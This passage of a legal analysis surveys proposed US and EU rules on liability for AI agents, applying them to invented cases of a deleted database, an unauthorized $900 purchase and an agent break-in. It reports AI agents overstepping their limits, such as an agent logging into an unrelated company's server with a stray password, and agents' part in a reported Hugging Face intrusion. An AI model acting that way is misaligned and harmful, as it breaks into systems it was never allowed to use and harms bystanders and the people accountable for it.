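The legislative session in which SB 813 began ended in November 2026, so any unfinished version would have to start again.

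### Federal law in place of state law

Companies that operate nationwide can fairly object to following fifty sets of AI rules. Several federal proposals would *preempt* state laws, meaning that federal law would override them. Most claims for negligence, defective products and broken contracts arise under state law, so the wording of a preemption clause could matter more than any new right to sue.

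Roll Call (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft from June that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Her later CLAIM Act, by contrast, would allow more lawsuits, though the two could be compatible if Congress replaced state safety rules but kept the right to sue. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the June draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

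In September, Senate negotiators discussed another text that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In negligence, a victim can enforce the duty of care. A duty that only the secretary can enforce might prevent some break-ins, but it wouldn't compensate the victims.

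The Trump America AI Act, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, would increase liability for AI and override some state AI rules, while still letting states protect people more strongly. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers and deployers would have to prevent foreseeable harm. The law firm thinks the bill's savings clause, which preserves other laws, may leave states a lot of room to regulate.

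President Trump has issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal a state's negligence law. A statute that names AI, such as California's ban on defendants blaming the AI, is a more obvious target than a general rule about defective products.

The administration's position is therefore less friendly to victims than its support for lawsuits suggests. A government can't rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe if it also removes the state laws that people sue under. The administration could support both lawsuits and preemption by limiting preemption to rules on how companies build and test models, and stating expressly that state tort and contract claims survive.

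### Users and deployers as principals

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, start from the problem that many laws depend on what someone intended, but an AI program has no intentions. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they propose that courts judge the program's actions by objective standards. A court could ask whether the conduct was reasonable, or presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies behind the program would be responsible for the result, much as a principal is responsible for what a human agent does.

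The best argument for these proposals is that nobody should owe a lighter duty for using software instead of a person. If the user in ENTRY had sent a human assistant who logged in to an unrelated company's server with a password found in a file, the assistant would have entered on purpose. When an agent does the same thing, no one has the intent that the hacking statutes require, so the company has no claim under them.

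The proposal fills that gap by imputing intent, but it holds someone responsible for an intention that nobody had. The toolmaker is a better choice than the user, who asked only for a report. Ayres and Balkin's principle covers everyone who designs or deploys an AI program, so a court would still need a rule for choosing among them. Imputed intent would also be alarming in a criminal case. A legislature could limit it to civil suits, but it would then have to separate the civil and criminal parts of the CFAA, which now share the same wording.

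In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. He argues that they raise the familiar problems of hiring a person, who knows things the employer doesn't, has discretion, may serve somebody else's interests and may delegate the work. Employers respond by paying for good results, monitoring the work and punishing disloyalty. Kolt argues that these methods work badly for software that acts very fast, makes decisions that are hard to interpret and isn't deterred by the threat of dismissal. He calls for new technical and legal systems that make agents' activities visible and support liability for the harm they cause.

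Kolt's comparison explains why a confirmation step is so valuable, since the step is one of the few points where a user can supervise an agent. The comparison doesn't give a rule for dividing the $100,000 in DELETION. A judge could use it to decide what care a toolmaker owes, but would need some other law to make the toolmaker pay.

*Law at the Speed of AI* considers a harsher version of the principal's responsibility, strict liability for whoever deploys an agent. It warns that companies may avoid using agents if they can't manage or insure that risk. It proposes registering every agent to an identified legal person, with a digital record of the authority under which the agent acts. In ENTRY, the company could then quickly find out whose agent had entered its server. Criminals wouldn't register their agents, but a website could refuse unregistered ones. Strict liability for deployers would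 leave the firm in DELETION worse off, because it deployed the agent and would therefore owe its customer the $25,000 for a bug in someone else's code.

Neither scholarly theory nor the registry has the force of law, but judges can adopt arguments like Ayres and Balkin's without new legislation.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance for toolmakers, much like that for drivers, wouldn't change who is liable but would ensure that money is available to pay claims. In the earlier division of DELETION's loss, an insolvent toolmaker left the customer $17,500 short under several liability. An insurer would cover that shortfall. Insurance wouldn't help the customer much if a $240 cap still limited the claim, since an insurer owes no more than the toolmaker does.

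A no-fault fund would pay victims without determining who was to blame. Haykel notes that the US program for vaccine injuries, funded by the industry, has paid over $4 billion this way since the 1980s. He suggests a trial fund for financial agents that would cover unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount. This would suit PURCHASE very well. The consumer would receive the $900 after proving that the agent bought the ticket without permission, and would not have to argue over who initiated the payment or whether handing over the card counts against them.

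Such a fund could be cheap. If ten million people used shopping agents and one in 2,000 lost $900 each year, it would pay 5,000 claims a year, or $4.5 million. That comes to 45 cents per user before administrative costs and fraud. But these rates are hypothetical, and Haykel considers the lack of real figures a serious obstacle. If the true rate were one in 50, the fund would owe $180 million.

He also warns that if membership is voluntary, the safest toolmakers may leave to avoid subsidizing the others, and that a toolmaker that knows the fund will pay has less reason to fix its bugs. Compulsory membership solves the first problem. For the second, Haykel points to the federal fund for oil spills, which pays victims when the polluter can't or won't and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A fund for agents could do the same, which would spare the consumer a lawsuit and still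 make the toolmaker pay.

Losses like the one in DELETION are harder to pool because business losses vary so much. A fund might pay a fixed amount for a deleted database, but a careful firm would then receive the same as one that never made a backup. The company in ENTRY would need a fund that covered bystanders, and a trial limited to financial transactions would exclude it. Haykel's trial fund remains a proposal.

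### Changing what a victim has to prove

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive (2022) would have made fault-based claims easier to win. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending.

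The strongest argument for the proposal was that a victim may be able to show that a company skipped a required test, but not how that led a model to a particular decision. The proposal would also have helped people whom the EU's product liability directive leaves out, because companies could have brought claims too and national law could have allowed compensation for purely economic losses.

Industry groups and several governments thought the proposal unnecessary so soon after the new product liability rules. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and did so later that year. Supporters could reply that the two texts covered different people. For example, the ten-person firm in DELETION gets no compensation under the product liability directive.

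Even so, the withdrawn directive would have changed little in the invented cases. The firm can already show what caused its loss. Shopping and coding agents would rarely count as high-risk, so neither the consumer nor the firm could have used the disclosure rule. For the same reason, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The company in ENTRY might have benefited from the presumption, but only after proving that someone was at fault.

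Haykel's American version would shift more of the burden. If an agent departed from published, peer-reviewed reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could rebut that presumption by showing that it had followed the applicable standards or, if there were none, that it had put reasonable safeguards in place and maintained them. He argues that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. His rule would help most in ENTRY, where the company can't inspect the toolmaker's credential check. It wouldn't change the cap or the economic loss rule, which are the firm's main obstacles in DELETION.

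Courts can't apply such a presumption without standards, and few exist for agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act after the Hugging Face intrusion. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for securing agents (Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading AI companies to report incidents and be able to shut their models down (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). Neither bill is mainly about compensation, but a victim could cite a NIST standard as evidence of what a careful toolmaker does, and an incident report as evidence of what a developer already knew.

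### Consent and identification

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. The rules attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, but protect the consumer from some unexpected ones. In return, the supplier must give the consumer control over the assistant, including a way to stop it from concluding a contract.

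In PURCHASE, these rules would probably leave the consumer bound to an innocent seller but give the consumer a clearer claim against the toolmaker for failing to provide the promised control. A consumer group could object that the consumer still pays first and then has to recover the money from the toolmaker, but the alternative is to make the seller bear the cost of a program it never chose. The rules don't cover the firm in DELETION or the company in ENTRY, and they have no force unless a legislature adopts them.

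In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require large online platforms to let in agents that users have authorized. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill would give Perplexity much of what it sought in its dispute with Amazon. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, argues that truly independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid manipulative website designs.

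In exchange, the agent's provider would take on duties. A summary of the June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted "custodial user agents", which individuals would designate to act on their behalf. The draft would require these agents to act in the user's best interest and make clear to websites that they had valid authorization.

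A provider with a legal duty to act in the user's best interest looks much more like a legal agent than a seller of software, which would strengthen the consumer's position in PURCHASE. How much would depend on whether consumers could enforce the duty themselves or had to wait for the FTC. On disclosure, Riedl and Desai point out that a person who deals with a human agent often needs to know who the principal is, and that computer scientists have paid little attention to that need. A store that knew it was dealing with software could ask for confirmation before charging $900.

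Identification would help less in ENTRY, because the agent might truthfully show that a user had authorized it to fetch a report but still lack the other company's permission. Warner's access rules also concern large online platforms, not an ordinary company's server.

### Rewriting the hacking statute

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The bill followed a Senate hearing the day before on how developers could be held liable (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

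The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. At the hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm explained that existing law struggles with computer crimes that no human intended, a problem the bill addresses by judging developers on their safeguards.

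In ENTRY, the user would still owe nothing, because the user had no idea the agent might break in. The toolmaker would face a serious risk of liability if the law counted it as a developer, because its agent could plainly get into other computers and a check on stray credentials is a reasonable safeguard. The company could at last recover its investigation costs under a hacking statute. OpenAI developed and operated its own agents, so both tests would apply to it in a case like Hugging Face's.

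The sponsors would have to address the last sentence of section 1030(g), which bars CFAA lawsuits over negligently designed software. A claim that a toolmaker should have built a better credential check closely resembles a negligent design claim. Unless the new text overrides this bar, a court might still apply it to the claim Congress had created.

Criminal punishment is a more serious difficulty, because "should have known" is a negligence standard and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the senators' argument that civil and criminal liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. This argument is persuasive for damages but not for prison, since it would also justify jailing people for almost any careless mistake. Congress could keep the "should have known" test for civil claims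 and require knowledge or recklessness for crimes.

Hawley's call for new AI rules also puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill had not passed by early December.

The bill does not cover DELETION or PURCHASE, because neither involves a break-in. The table compares the main proposals, assuming that the firm in DELETION and the victim in ENTRY are companies.

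| Proposal | DELETION | PURCHASE | ENTRY | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | May remove the cap on the firm's contract claim | Toolmaker probably pays the $900 | No new claim for the company | Introduced |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Might help the customer | No change | Might reach the model developer | Not enacted in 2025 |
| RISE Act | No change | No change | No change | Introduced |
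| SB 813 | Could defeat the firm's property claim | No change | Little change | Session over |
| Trial fund for financial agents | No change | Fund pays the $900 | No change | Proposal only |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Little change | Little change | Might help prove causation | Withdrawn |
| European Law Institute's rules | No change | Clearer claim against the toolmaker | No change | Model text only |
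| AI Agent Accountability Act | No change | No change | Toolmaker may have to pay | Introduced |

The firm in DELETION gains the least from these proposals, although its case involves the clearest defect and the largest loss. Lawmakers have concentrated on injured individuals and hacked bystanders rather than small businesses that clicked "I agree". Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act is the provision most likely to help the firm, and Congress could pass it alone, without deciding whether software is a product or imposing strict liability.
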